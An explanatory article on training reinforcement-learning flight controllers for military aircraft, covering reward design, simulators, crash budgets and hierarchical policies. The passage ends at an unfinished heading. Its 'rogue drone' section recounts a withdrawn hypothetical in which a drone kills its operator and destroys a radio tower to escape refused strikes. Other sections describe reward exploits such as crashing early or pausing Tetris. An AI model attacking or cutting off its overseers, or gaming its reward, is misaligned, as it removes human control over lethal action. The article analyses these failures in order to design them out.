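# Reinforcement learning for military aircraft control: how the environment and action set are bounded, and what safety that gives

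## How an aircraft controller learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. The software becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores, without being told which action was correct. After enough attempts, it can learn a usable rule for flying an aircraft. Research groups have applied the method to recovering aircraft from dives and spins, to holding a commanded pitch or roll rate and, in the United States, to close-range air combat.

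Before training starts, engineers bound the controller by building the environment it practises in, usually a computer simulation, and fixing the set of commands it can issue. The safety these bounds give depends on the stage, because practising in a simulator, flying with a finished controller and continuing to learn in the air pose different risks to people and aircraft.

### One recovery, step by step

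In an early example from 1997, *Automated Aircraft Recovery via Reinforcement Learning*, Monaco, Ward and Barto trained software to return a simulated F-16 to straight and level flight as quickly as possible by controlling only its pitch.

The aircraft's *state* is its full description at one instant, including its pitch rate, airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The learner, or *agent*, receives an *observation*, which may be the whole state, part of it or quantities computed from it. The designer chooses what the observation includes. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) gave some controllers only position and velocity, while others also received the angle of the Sun and the direction of the nearest uninspected part of the target.

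An *action* is the command that the agent issues at one decision. The 1997 agent could apply a force of −6, −3, 0, +3 or +6 pounds to the control stick, and these five forces were its *action set*. Conventional software called an inner-loop controller translated the stick force into a desired pitch rate and moved the simulated control surfaces to match, so the agent never moved an elevator directly. The *environment* was everything outside the agent, including the aircraft model, the inner-loop controller and the scoring.

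The score is called the *reward*. Monaco and colleagues set it at −1 for every time step until the aircraft was level. At fifty steps a second, an eleven-second recovery totals about −550 and a twelve-second one about −600, so the fastest recovery scores highest, and the designers did not have to describe how to fly it. Most algorithms also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. One run from a starting state to an end condition is an *episode*. Monaco and colleagues began each episode with the nose at a random angle, at first within 10 degrees of the balanced attitude and later within 45.

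The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and learning means changing that rule. At every step the agent observes and acts, then the simulation updates the aircraft's state and returns a reward and a new observation. The 1997 program kept an estimate of how good each stick force was in each situation. After each step, it compared the old estimate with the sum of the reward just received and the estimate for the best force in the new situation, then adjusted its numerical weights to reduce the difference. It sometimes tried forces other than the one with the highest estimate. Without this *exploration*, it could not have discovered that a force with a low estimate was in fact a good one.

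When the aircraft would have struck the ground, the simulation logged it and let the episode continue. Monaco and colleagues found from the log that no policy could have recovered from the steepest dives, because the strongest permitted pull, 6 pounds, did not raise the nose in time. They therefore widened the action set to nine forces between −12 and +12 pounds. The policy that had worked before now kept overshooting level flight and correcting, so the aircraft oscillated without end. It recovered consistently only after they had enlarged the input from about 30 numbers to about 180 and trained for some 72 hours on a workstation that ran at twice real time.

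They then switched off learning and exploration and tested the resulting *frozen policy*. It levelled the aircraft from 45 degrees off balance in 11 to 12 seconds, with an altitude gain or loss of at most about 1,667 feet. In a further round, they limited the acceleration at the pilot's seat to between −1.5 and 3.5 g, and the agent learned to stay within that limit from nearly all of the starting angles. This was observed only in simulation, and there is no proof that the agent will always respect the limit.

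Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recovery function for a Turkish Aerospace jet trainer, with two actions, the aileron and elevator stick commands. Their work shows how literally an agent follows its reward. When they rewarded only wings-level attitude and a level flight path, the commands oscillated. They then penalised rapid changes of command, but too heavy a penalty produced an agent that did nothing. The policy was also exposing the pilot to strong negative g, so they ended any episode that went below −2 g. From a nose-high start, the new policy rolled the aircraft past 90 degrees and brought the flight path down before levelling the wings.

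### How PPO and SAC change the policy

In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and its output can be any value in a range instead of one of five. For example, Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) use continuous outputs for spin recovery in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*. Two training algorithms are common in this literature.

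Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, runs the current policy for a while, collects what happened, and makes several passes over that batch to improve the policy before collecting a new one. For each action in the batch it works out an advantage, A, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. It also computes a ratio, r: the probability of that action under the changed policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The quantity that it maximises, averaged over the batch, is

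min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy pulled the stick hard in some situation with probability 0.30, and the pull turned out well. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.36, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain from this sample. The clip thereby discourages the large jumps that can wreck a half-trained policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip at all.

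PPO is *on-policy*, meaning that it needs fresh data once the policy has changed. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is *off-policy*. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them after the policy that produced them has changed (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018, *Soft Actor-Critic*). One network, the critic, estimates the long-run score of taking an action in a state, and a second, the actor, shifts towards actions with high estimates. SAC also adds a reward bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices, so the agent narrows its choices only where doing so earns enough extra reward. In their jet-trainer work, Demir and colleagues tried PPO, SAC and a third algorithm, TD3. SAC did best, although one task in one simulator is weak evidence for a general ranking.

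Neither algorithm by itself distinguishes safe flight from unsafe flight. PPO's clip limits how much the policy changes between updates, but it does not limit how the aircraft moves. The update rule will not discourage a dive into the ground unless the reward, the end conditions or the action set does.

### Why the practice happens in simulation

Ryan Hefron, who managed the Air Combat Evolution programme at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), told reporters that an agent gets stick, rudder and throttle inputs, tries different things, and learns to control the vehicle over millions and in some cases billions of runs. He also warned against treating such agents as persons, since they are blocks of software produced by optimisation, and "choose" and "learn" are best read with that in mind.

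The practice has to take place in simulation because it needs so many runs. If a run lasted one minute, a million runs would take almost two years of uninterrupted flying and a billion would take about 1,900. Computers can run many simulated flights at once and faster than real time. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a page from a company that took part in the programme, claims millions of simulated dogfights in training that runs around the clock. Haarnoja and colleagues note that outside air combat, too, even relatively simple tasks can require millions of steps.

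The other reason is that an untrained policy flies badly, and exploration makes it try actions that currently seem unwise. In the 1997 simulation, hitting the ground only added a line to a log.

Developers therefore usually model the aircraft first, then train the controller on the model, and then fly it. In the early 2000s, Ng, Kim and colleagues, in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a mathematical model to a helicopter's dynamics and used it to learn hovering and competition manoeuvres. DARPA's programme had planned a stage with smaller aircraft between the simulator and the full-sized jet. According to DARPA (2023), it skipped that stage, and four teams flew their algorithms on the X-62A, a highly modified two-seat F-16.

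### Three meanings of safe exploration

People who call this kind of learning safe can have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest safety claim is that training harms nothing real. If every trial takes place in software, this is true regardless of the policy, the reward or the action set, so it is no evidence of what the policy will do in an aircraft.

A stronger claim is that the frozen policy is safe in flight, after exploration has ended. This depends partly on the simulator's accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues used policies trained in simulation, without modification, on quadrotors that imitated spacecraft motion. They also added run time assurance, a separate monitor that corrects unsafe commands. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the software, though Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

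The most demanding claim is that the agent can keep learning in flight without causing harm. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from the previous claim by noting that methods that produce a safe policy only at the end of learning suit systems with accurate simulations, while many real systems also need safety during training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly.

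Aircraft controllers were learning in flight before reinforcement learning was used for this purpose. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA and Boeing programme that ran from 1999 to 2009 and, in its later flights, let neural networks adapt aboard an F-15B. The programme used adaptive control, which corrects a conventional controller's errors as they appear. The networks improved pitch performance under simulated structural damage, but with control-surface faults the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional roll oscillations caused by the pilot's own corrections.

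The clearest evidence for reinforcement learning itself comes from a civil aircraft. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) report trials in 2022 and 2023 in which a controller learned from scratch aboard a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. Each trial began with 20 to 25 seconds of preset control movements, from which the software estimated how the aircraft responded. After each trial, the software discarded everything it had learned. Five of the 21 trials failed, including one in which the software had the sign of the aircraft's response wrong and issued inverted commands. All five failures were among the first ten trials, in which the stages of learning ran one after another. The eleven later trials, in which learning continued throughout the manoeuvre, all met their criteria. The team, rather than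 the learning algorithm, limited the risk by controlling one axis at a time, flying several thousand feet up, and using airspace whose dimensions it had agreed with the pilots beforehand.

Safety during learning can also be proved under certain conditions. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious fallback policy. Before each action, their method adds the harm accumulated so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the fallback. If the total is below a set budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise the fallback takes over. They prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every learning episode. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe under every model still considered plausible, that the true dynamics lie within the learned model's stated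 uncertainty, and that the dynamics are smooth to a known degree. If the fallback comes from a simulator, the gap between simulator and reality must also have a known bound. For a fighter near the edge of its performance, each of these assumptions would need separate evidence.

### The argument for bounded learning

The case that a bounded learner is safe to put in a military aircraft can be set out as five premises.

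1. The learner acts only in simulation while it is learning.
2. It can choose only actions that its designers have allowed.
3. Allowed actions cannot combine into harm, or a filter stops those that would.
4. The simulator resembles the aircraft closely enough for the policy's behaviour to carry over.
5. Limits on the aircraft catch in flight whatever the earlier measures have missed.

If all five premises hold, training hurts nobody and the frozen policy flies safely. The first premise alone makes training harmless, but flight safety depends only on the other four, some of which are harder to establish than others. An engineer can read the code to confirm that only allowed actions are possible. Whether the simulator is accurate enough, or an in-flight limit acts soon enough, depends on the physics of the particular aircraft. The argument does not cover an agent that keeps learning in the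 air, because that breaks the first premise.

Limiting the agent to fewer, gentler commands can make a crash unavoidable, so the third premise is where intuition is most likely to mislead. In the 1997 experiments, all five stick forces were mild, and no sequence of them could prevent a crash from the steepest dives. Monaco and colleagues solved this by allowing the agent to pull harder.

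## The simulated environment and what its boundaries do

Monaco and colleagues let their simulated F-16 keep flying after it hit the ground. They could instead have ended the episode or penalized the agent. Designers of training environments make many such decisions, which together determine what an agent can learn about danger.

Many recent projects put those decisions behind a standard interface, the Python library Gymnasium. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) describe one such environment, built at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*. The "reset" function starts a new episode. The "step" function takes the agent's action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that is true when the episode is over. The learning algorithm receives nothing else, so the ground, a wall or an enemy missile can influence learning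 only through those values.

### What the designer specifies

The flight dynamics are the equations that turn a command into motion, and they can be crude. In Strand and colleagues' model, the agent sets a desired height, speed and course, an autopilot works out an acceleration and a rate of turn, and a short calculation moves the aircraft. They left out gravity and air pressure and capped the accelerations and turn rates instead. An aircraft in that model cannot stall, so no agent trained in it learns to avoid stalling. These simplifications make the model fast. It produced 1,290 hours of simulated flight in 4 hours 18 minutes on one six-core computer, about 300 times faster than real time.

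Other air-combat projects use JSBSim, an open-source flight model that dates from 1996. It supplies general models of aerodynamics, engines, control systems and mass, and reads each aircraft's details from files, according to SPEC's *748.flightdm_r*, which describes a processor benchmark based on it. The public data for the F-16 come largely from wind-tunnel tests of a scale model at subsonic speeds, which NASA published in 1979, as Pine Tree Labs' *Subsonic F-16* explains. The F-16 file bundled with jsbsim.js, a JavaScript version of JSBSim, also lists two popular aviation books among its sources. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) offers F-16 models from the public literature as a test problem for methods of verifying control software. A C++ version, *f16_flight_dynamics*, comes with no claim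 about its accuracy, and an agent trained on such a model also learns its errors.

An agent can learn to avoid a boundary only if its observations contain information about that boundary. Strand and colleagues trained a wingman to hold formation on a leader. The wingman observed only the course and speed of the point it should occupy, and the bearing and distance to that point. If the simulation had included a mountain, the wingman could not have detected it from those four numbers, so a penalty for hitting it could not have taught the wingman to steer around it.

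Starting states determine which situations come up often enough to learn from. Strand and colleagues placed both aircraft at random positions at the start of each episode. In *ACE*, a master's thesis that uses JSBSim's F-16, Greco started simulated dogfights from several geometries so that the agents would not overfit to a single opening.

Other aircraft are also part of the environment. For the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 competition in simulated close-range combat that was a precursor to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a range of opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) lists them in order of skill. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed. "Rosie" made small timed changes of height and speed, and "BUD FSM" picked a scripted response to the state of the fight. "AlphaMav0" had learned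 by reinforcement, playing against a store of its own earlier versions. Whenever the newest version won a large enough share of its games, the laboratory's software added a copy to the store. The software chose more skilled opponents more often. An agent trained this way meets only the behaviour of its predecessors, and the contest can become lopsided. In Greco's self-play, one agent ended up landing an average of 15 shots per episode and its opponent 1.7.

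An agent rewarded only at the end of a fight has very little to learn from. DeMay and colleagues describe two remedies. Reward shaping gives small rewards along the way for behaviour that experts consider good, but it is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour and restricts the solutions the agent can find. A curriculum starts with easier tasks and moves towards the real one, which can make shaping unnecessary.

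Strand and colleagues used a smooth reward. At d metres from the formation point, the wingman earned exp(−a·d²) per decision, where a = 0.0000005. The reward was 0.97 at 250 metres, 0.61 at one kilometre and almost zero at five.

An episode can end for reasons unrelated to danger. Strand and colleagues ended every episode after 360 simulated seconds, or sooner if every reward had stayed below one billionth for 180 seconds. By their formula, a reward that low means that the wingman was more than about 6.4 kilometres from its place. They added the second rule because early in training the two aircraft sometimes flew apart indefinitely, and the agent learned little from those flights. With the finished policy, the wingman came within 250 metres of its place in 7,597 of 9,000 test episodes. However, about half of the repeated training runs produced an agent that had apparently learned nothing.

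### Tunnel: an F-16 in a corridor

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) presents Tunnel, an environment small enough to examine in full, with three files and fewer than 300 lines of code. Teams in DARPA's programme often needed months to learn its software, and the programme gave them a fixed observation, action set and task. Search, a US Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, wanted researchers and pilots to be able to change all three within days.

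The simulated aircraft uses the F-16 model of Heidlauf and colleagues, which has 13 equations for forces, moments, attitude, position and engine lag. It starts at one end of a corridor and has to reach the other, about 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 kilometres) to the north. The corridor is four wingspans wide and four high. TensorAeroSpace's *F‑16 Fighting Falcon* gives the wingspan of an early F-16 as 9.45 metres, so the corridor is about 38 metres wide and 38 metres high.

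The agent controls the stick, rudder and throttle. Simulated range sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in a grid of directions. By default, the grid spans 45 degrees left, right, up and down in 3-degree steps, which gives 961 readings. The agent can also receive 16 numbers that describe the aircraft's state, such as roll, pitch and airspeed. A circle around the aircraft represents its size, and the environment resets when the circle touches a wall.

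Search's week-long trade study of different set-ups began with reinforcement learning. The hypothesis was that a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, would fly the corridor better than a plain one if both were trained with PPO. The first reward function penalised distance from the centre line. Search then replaced this penalty with rewards for passing evenly spaced targets along the corridor, however far off centre the aircraft was, and finally made the rewards rise by 100 per target, from 100 to 38,000.

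Neither network got through reliably, and their results did not differ significantly. Adding the aircraft's own state to the sensor readings made the results worse. The final version used only the last four readings from each of nine sensor directions.

*Search* also tested imitation learning, in which a network copies a working controller. It then added terrain and missile zones to the environment to make it more like combat.

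| Environment | Controller | Reached the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic corridor | Reinforcement learning, few sensor directions | Sometimes |
| Basic corridor | Reinforcement learning, many sensor directions | No |
| Basic corridor | Network that copied an autopilot | Reliably |
| Basic corridor | Network that copied a simple hand-built controller | No |
| Mission version | Autopilot with a correct map of threats | Reliably |
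| Mission version | Autopilot with an incorrect map of threats | Sometimes |
| Mission version | Autopilot making rapid height and heading changes | Sometimes |

The hand-built controller, a few lines of arithmetic, flew the corridor reliably, but the network that copied it did not. Search concluded that designers should choose the simplest method that works reliably. The study is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because one person ran it in about a week and graded the outcomes in words, without success rates. But it does show that realistic dynamics and a clear boundary are not enough to make an agent learn to stay inside.

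The mission version has a separate weakness. Its threat zones were circles in the simulation, but the aircraft planned its route from an outdated list of enemy positions, and a forward-looking camera could correct the list only for ground it happened to cover. When the camera missed a zone that had moved, the aircraft flew into it, because the controller had no access to the true boundary held in the simulation. Search notes that on the X-62A, the opposing aircraft supplied its own data to the agent, which avoided this problem.

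### What happens when the aircraft touches a wall

Search suggests that the walls could stand for an airspace limit, an altitude tolerance or the edge of a missile's reach. After the agent issues a stick command, the flight model computes the aircraft's new position, and the program resets if the aircraft has touched a wall. Because this check happens after the aircraft moves, it doesn't prevent the violation, and the agent can issue the same command from the same place in the next episode. The boundary marks a state as bad but doesn't stop the agent from entering it, whereas a shield removes commands before the agent chooses.

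The program also makes this comparison only at time steps. If the steps are one second apart, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second could cross a forbidden zone 200 metres wide between two checks without the program detecting it. The agent would then learn that breaking the rule has no consequence.

A reset discourages the agent from hitting the wall by cutting off future reward. In Search's final scheme, all 380 targets together are worth 7,239,000 points, but the first half are worth only 1,814,500, so an aircraft that hits the wall halfway along gets about a quarter of the possible score. Search describes no separate penalty for touching the wall, and a full flight scores higher without one.

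When rewards are negative, the same reset can instead encourage crashing, because it ends the deductions. The first scheme only deducted points for distance from the centre, so a perfect flight scored zero. If the deduction were one point per metre per step, a policy that stayed 5 metres off centre for 500 steps would lose 2,500 points, while one that averaged 10 metres off and hit the wall after 50 steps would lose only 500. Search does not report that the agent learned to crash early, but the scoring favoured early crashes while the agent was still flying badly.

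Monaco and colleagues would have had the same problem if they had ended the episode at the ground without a penalty. A good recovery lost about 550 points, but a dive that hit the ground after four seconds would have lost only 200, so the best-scoring policy would have been to crash as quickly as possible.

### How a crash can be the best-scoring choice

The usual answer is to add a penalty for crashing, but the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose that each step costs 1 point, a crash costs 100 and ends the episode, and arrival earns 50. An aircraft with 200 steps left to fly has these options:

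- fly on and arrive: −200 + 50 = −150
- crash at once: −100

Crashing scores 50 points more than flying on, so an algorithm that learns to crash is working correctly and the fault is in the reward values. Flying on scores higher only when fewer than 150 steps remain. With the same reward, training would therefore favour safe flight from a nearby start and a crash from a distant one, and tests from nearby starts alone would not reveal the problem.

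Discounting changes the result again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the 200 per-step penalties add up to about −87 and the arrival bonus shrinks to about 7, so flying on has a return of about −80, which is better than the return from crashing. The discount factor, which designers usually choose to help learning, can therefore determine whether crashing gives a higher return than flying on.

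When rewards are undiscounted and episodes last at most N steps, a crash penalty larger than N makes every crash score worse than even a flight that runs out of time. Designers can also reward progress instead of penalizing time, as Search did, so that the agent can gain more by flying longer.

A penalty above the threshold does not rule out crashes when the outcome is uncertain, because a route with a small crash risk can still have a higher expected score than a safe one. For example, a safe route of 60 steps scores −60 + 50 = −10, while a shortcut of 40 steps scores +10 if it succeeds but carries a probability p of a crash at the outset. With a penalty of 100, the shortcut's expected score is 10 − 110p, which is higher than −10 for any crash risk below about 18 per cent. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers that limit to about 0.2 per cent. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, and very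 large ones can leave an agent doing nothing, as happened in Demir and colleagues' work.

Greco's thesis has a penalty of each kind. In the simpler task, the F-16 had to reach a point in the air. The agent lost 500 points for leaving the permitted altitude band and gained 500 for reaching the target. It also lost a smaller amount at each step, which grew with errors in height, heading and attitude and with distance from the target. The agents learned to avoid the forbidden states much more easily than they learned to reach the target. Crashes fell to nearly zero after the early part of training, but the best agents reached the target in only 44 of 100 test episodes, and plain PPO in 28.

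Greco's published score formula does not fully account for those results. With positive weights, it could never yield more than 500 points, yet the agents averaged between 942 and 1,486. The training must have used another term, and without knowing it, readers cannot tell from the formula whether an agent could ever score better by crashing.

Penalizing crashes is more complicated with two agents, as in Greco's dogfight. In one version of the reward, an aircraft that crashed alone lost a fixed amount and its opponent gained the same amount, but if both crashed at the same moment, both scored zero. An agent about to lose points for being shot down could therefore improve its score by taking its opponent into the ground with it. The rule also rewarded each agent for driving the other into the ground. Greco trained the final agents with another version because it gave a better learning signal.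 That version deducted points for flying too low and for descending while low.

### Setting a budget for crashes

A designer may find it easier to say how many crashes are tolerable than how many points each should cost. The constrained Markov decision process is the standard way to write that down. A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the environment: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost c, which the designer keeps apart from the reward r. The task is to find the policy that will

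maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]
subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E means the average over many episodes, T is the last step and d is the budget. Both sums often include a discount factor. If c is 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 otherwise, and a crash ends the episode, then the second sum averages out to the probability of crashing in an episode. The cost could as well count the seconds spent above a load limit or inside a forbidden zone.

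A common way to solve this problem is to turn the budget back into a penalty and adjust the penalty automatically. The algorithm deducts λ points for each unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, it adds to λ an amount proportional to the measured cost minus the budget, without letting λ fall below zero. With a budget of 0.01, a measured crash rate of 0.05 and a proportionality factor of 1,000, λ rises by 40 points. It keeps rising while the policy crashes too often, and falls when the crash rate is below the budget. The designer chooses the crash rate and the algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it, whereas with a fixed penalty the crash rate depends on the penalty the designer chose. This avoids the error in the 200-step example, where the designer set the penalty too low, provided that some policy meets the budget and the search finds it.

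A budget of 0.01 expected crashes per episode still permits, on average, 10,000 crashes in a million episodes. That does no harm in a simulator, but no air force would accept it on real aircraft. Search cites US Air Force test guidance that counts a risk of one in ten as high, one in ten thousand as medium and one in ten million as negligible. The budget's risk of one in a hundred falls between high and medium.

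The constraint also applies only to the policy that training is meant to produce, not to the policies tried during training. If a run of a million training episodes has crashes in half of the first 100,000 and in one in a hundred of the remaining 900,000, it contains 59,000 crashes, yet its final policy meets the budget exactly. Staying within a budget throughout training requires an additional mechanism, such as the cautious fallback policy of Wendl and colleagues, and depends on the assumptions behind that mechanism.

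Because the budget limits only the average crash rate, a policy can stay within it and still crash every time in some situations. If one episode in a hundred starts in a steep dive, a policy that crashes in all of those episodes and no others meets a budget of 0.01. That guarantee would not protect a pilot whose aircraft is in a steep dive. The designer can set a separate budget for dives, but only after thinking of them as a separate case.

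Checking the budget also takes many flights. A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a crash. Testers would need to run about 300 episodes to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, and those episodes would have to start from the same mix of situations as the flights they are meant to represent.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

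A story told by a US Air Force colonel in May 2023 illustrates the difference between deducting points for an action and making it impossible. Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, when the operator refused some strikes, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send the refusals. Hamilton described this as something that had happened, saying "We were training it in simulation".

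No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice to its report on 2 June. In the notice, Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* also quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment", and reports that Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had conducted any such simulation.

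No evidence for a simulation remained once Hamilton withdrew the story, because he was its only source. Soon after the denial, The War Zone pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at his base. That was a reasonable doubt about the spokesperson, but it does not apply to Hamilton, who ran the base's test operations.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, though it may still be a sound argument about scoring. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, gave a qualified defence of it in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled*. He said reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things because they follow directions literally or find a loophole in the reward, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers.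 His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that the events could have happened as Hamilton described them.

These events could happen in a simulator only if its designer included the operator as an object that weapons can destroy, allowed the drone to fire at it, and let the episode continue afterwards. The designer would also have to treat silence as permission, so that a dead operator no longer blocks any strike. The War Zone asked at the time how a system that needed human approval before a strike could have attacked its operator.

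Suppose someone did build such a simulator, with ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator approves six strikes and refuses four. A drone that obeys scores 6, while one that first kills the operator can strike all ten sites and score 10. The only incentive to kill the operator is the four extra points.

A penalty of 50 for killing the operator would lower the score for that choice to −40, well below the score for obedience. But any policy that can prevent the refusals would still gain four points from the four refused sites, and destroying the tower does so without a penalty, for a score of 10. If destroying the tower were also penalized, the drone could still fly out of radio range. Each penalty covers one route that the designer has thought of, while the reward for finding another stays the same. The agent also learns about a penalty by incurring it, so training would include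 simulated attacks on the operator before it discouraged them.

If the action set contains no command to fire at the operator, the drone cannot do so in any episode, including the first, no matter how many points are at stake. The War Zone asked why the designers in the story had not blocked the attack this way, by geofencing or other means, instead of deducting points for it. If they had removed only that command, however, the drone could still have targeted the tower and scored 10 points for destroying it.

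A better rule blocks every weapon release that the operator has not explicitly approved, so the drone cannot fire if the operator is silent. Killing the operator, destroying the tower and flying out of range would all require an unapproved shot or cut the drone off from further approvals. The score for silencing the operator at the start therefore falls from 10 to 0, compared with 6 for obeying. The rule would prevent the attack in the story and remove the reason for it. Its safety would still depend on the operator being right about the approved target, since an approved strike on a missile site kills anyone standing next to it.

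## The action set: from control surfaces to tactical commands

A drone can do its job without being able to fire unapproved shots, so its designers lose little by removing that command. Flight commands are harder to remove because every aircraft has to descend, turn and slow down, even though each of these movements can destroy it. Designers therefore keep the movements, decide how directly the agent controls them, and leave the rest of the control to conventional software.

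### Levels of control

The most direct option is to let the agent move the control surfaces. On an F-16 this would be hard even for a person. Search explains that the airframe has relaxed static stability, which makes it more manoeuvrable but means that it does not settle back into steady flight after a disturbance. A flight control system corrects it continuously, and the pilot's stick movement is only a "request" to that system. An agent that moved the surfaces directly would have to make all of those corrections, with no inner-loop controller to compensate for a late or wrong one. Search considers this unlikely to succeed, but the support it cites is an article on the website of a flight simulator, Falcon BMS, which is weak evidence.

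One level up, the agent controls the stick, rudder and throttle, as in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which issued aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands 50 times per simulated second. Despite their names, these commands were inputs to the F-16's flight control system, like a pilot's. That system keeps the aircraft stable, but the agent decides how hard to pull and for how long, so it can still fly the aircraft into the ground.

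Control at this level is also sensitive to very small errors. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001 on different graphics processors. At 50 commands a second the differences compounded, and the agent lost some fights it would otherwise have won. To fix this, the team trained every policy with its commands cut to two decimal places, which turned a practically continuous action set into a grid.

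An agent can instead command the aircraft's attitude, which is its roll, pitch and yaw angles. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this with a quadrotor in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy chose a total thrust and a desired attitude a hundred times a second, and an onboard flight controller worked out the motor speeds. They chose attitude commands partly because real quadrotors usually limit them to prevent manoeuvres that could cause loss of control, and partly because the simulated commands then match those that a real flight controller accepts.

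When the agent commands heading, altitude and speed, an inner-loop controller banks the aircraft, holds the nose up through the turn and adjusts the throttle. The agent no longer has to coordinate stick and rudder, but it can still choose a heading that leads towards a missile or an altitude below the next ridge.

### Choosing among trained manoeuvres

The agent can also choose among complete flying policies. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level policy makes the broad decisions and lower-level policies carry them out. Pope and colleagues trained three lower-level policies, each able to fight on its own. The first maneuvered to get behind the opponent and stay there. The second took the most damaging shots available, even if that exposed it to a counter-move, and the third took lower-scoring shots to keep its position.

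The team then froze all three policies and trained a selector, which picked one of them ten times per simulated second. The chosen policy issued five commands between picks. A lower-level policy took up to a month to train, and a selector up to a week. The selector had only three actions, but the aircraft could still make every movement that the three policies could command.

An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck", lost the fight. The lower-level policies therefore trained with a penalty that depended on height h in feet:

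−4 · (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20)))

The penalty is about 0.03 points per step at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet. Pope and colleagues gave the selector the same penalty because, even though each policy alone had learned to avoid the deck, the selector could learn combinations of switches between policies that took the aircraft too low. For example, one policy might start a dive that it would have ended in time, but the selector could hand the aircraft to another policy halfway down. The second policy would then have to recover from a dive that it might never have started.

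Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the full agent in 300 fights each, and the agents broke the deck limit 30 times in those 3,900 fights. In 2,600 of the fights, the opponent was one of the two shooting policies flying alone. In these fights, the lone policies broke the limit 51 times and the full agents broke it 29 times. By this rough comparison, switching between policies did not make violations more common overall, and the individual policies had not learned to avoid the deck reliably.

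The results also don't show how much the selector's penalty helped. The one version whose selector trained without it broke the limit in 3 of 300 fights, and the other twelve together did so in 27 of 3,600, which is too small a difference to interpret. The version that Lockheed Martin entered in the competition had no breaches in its 300 test fights, which is encouraging but only just enough to make a breach rate of 1 per cent unlikely.

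*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics* (2025) applies a similar division to groups of aircraft. Control policies first learn to fight individually, and a commander is then trained on top of them to pursue mission targets.

### BVR Sim and its 4,050 choices

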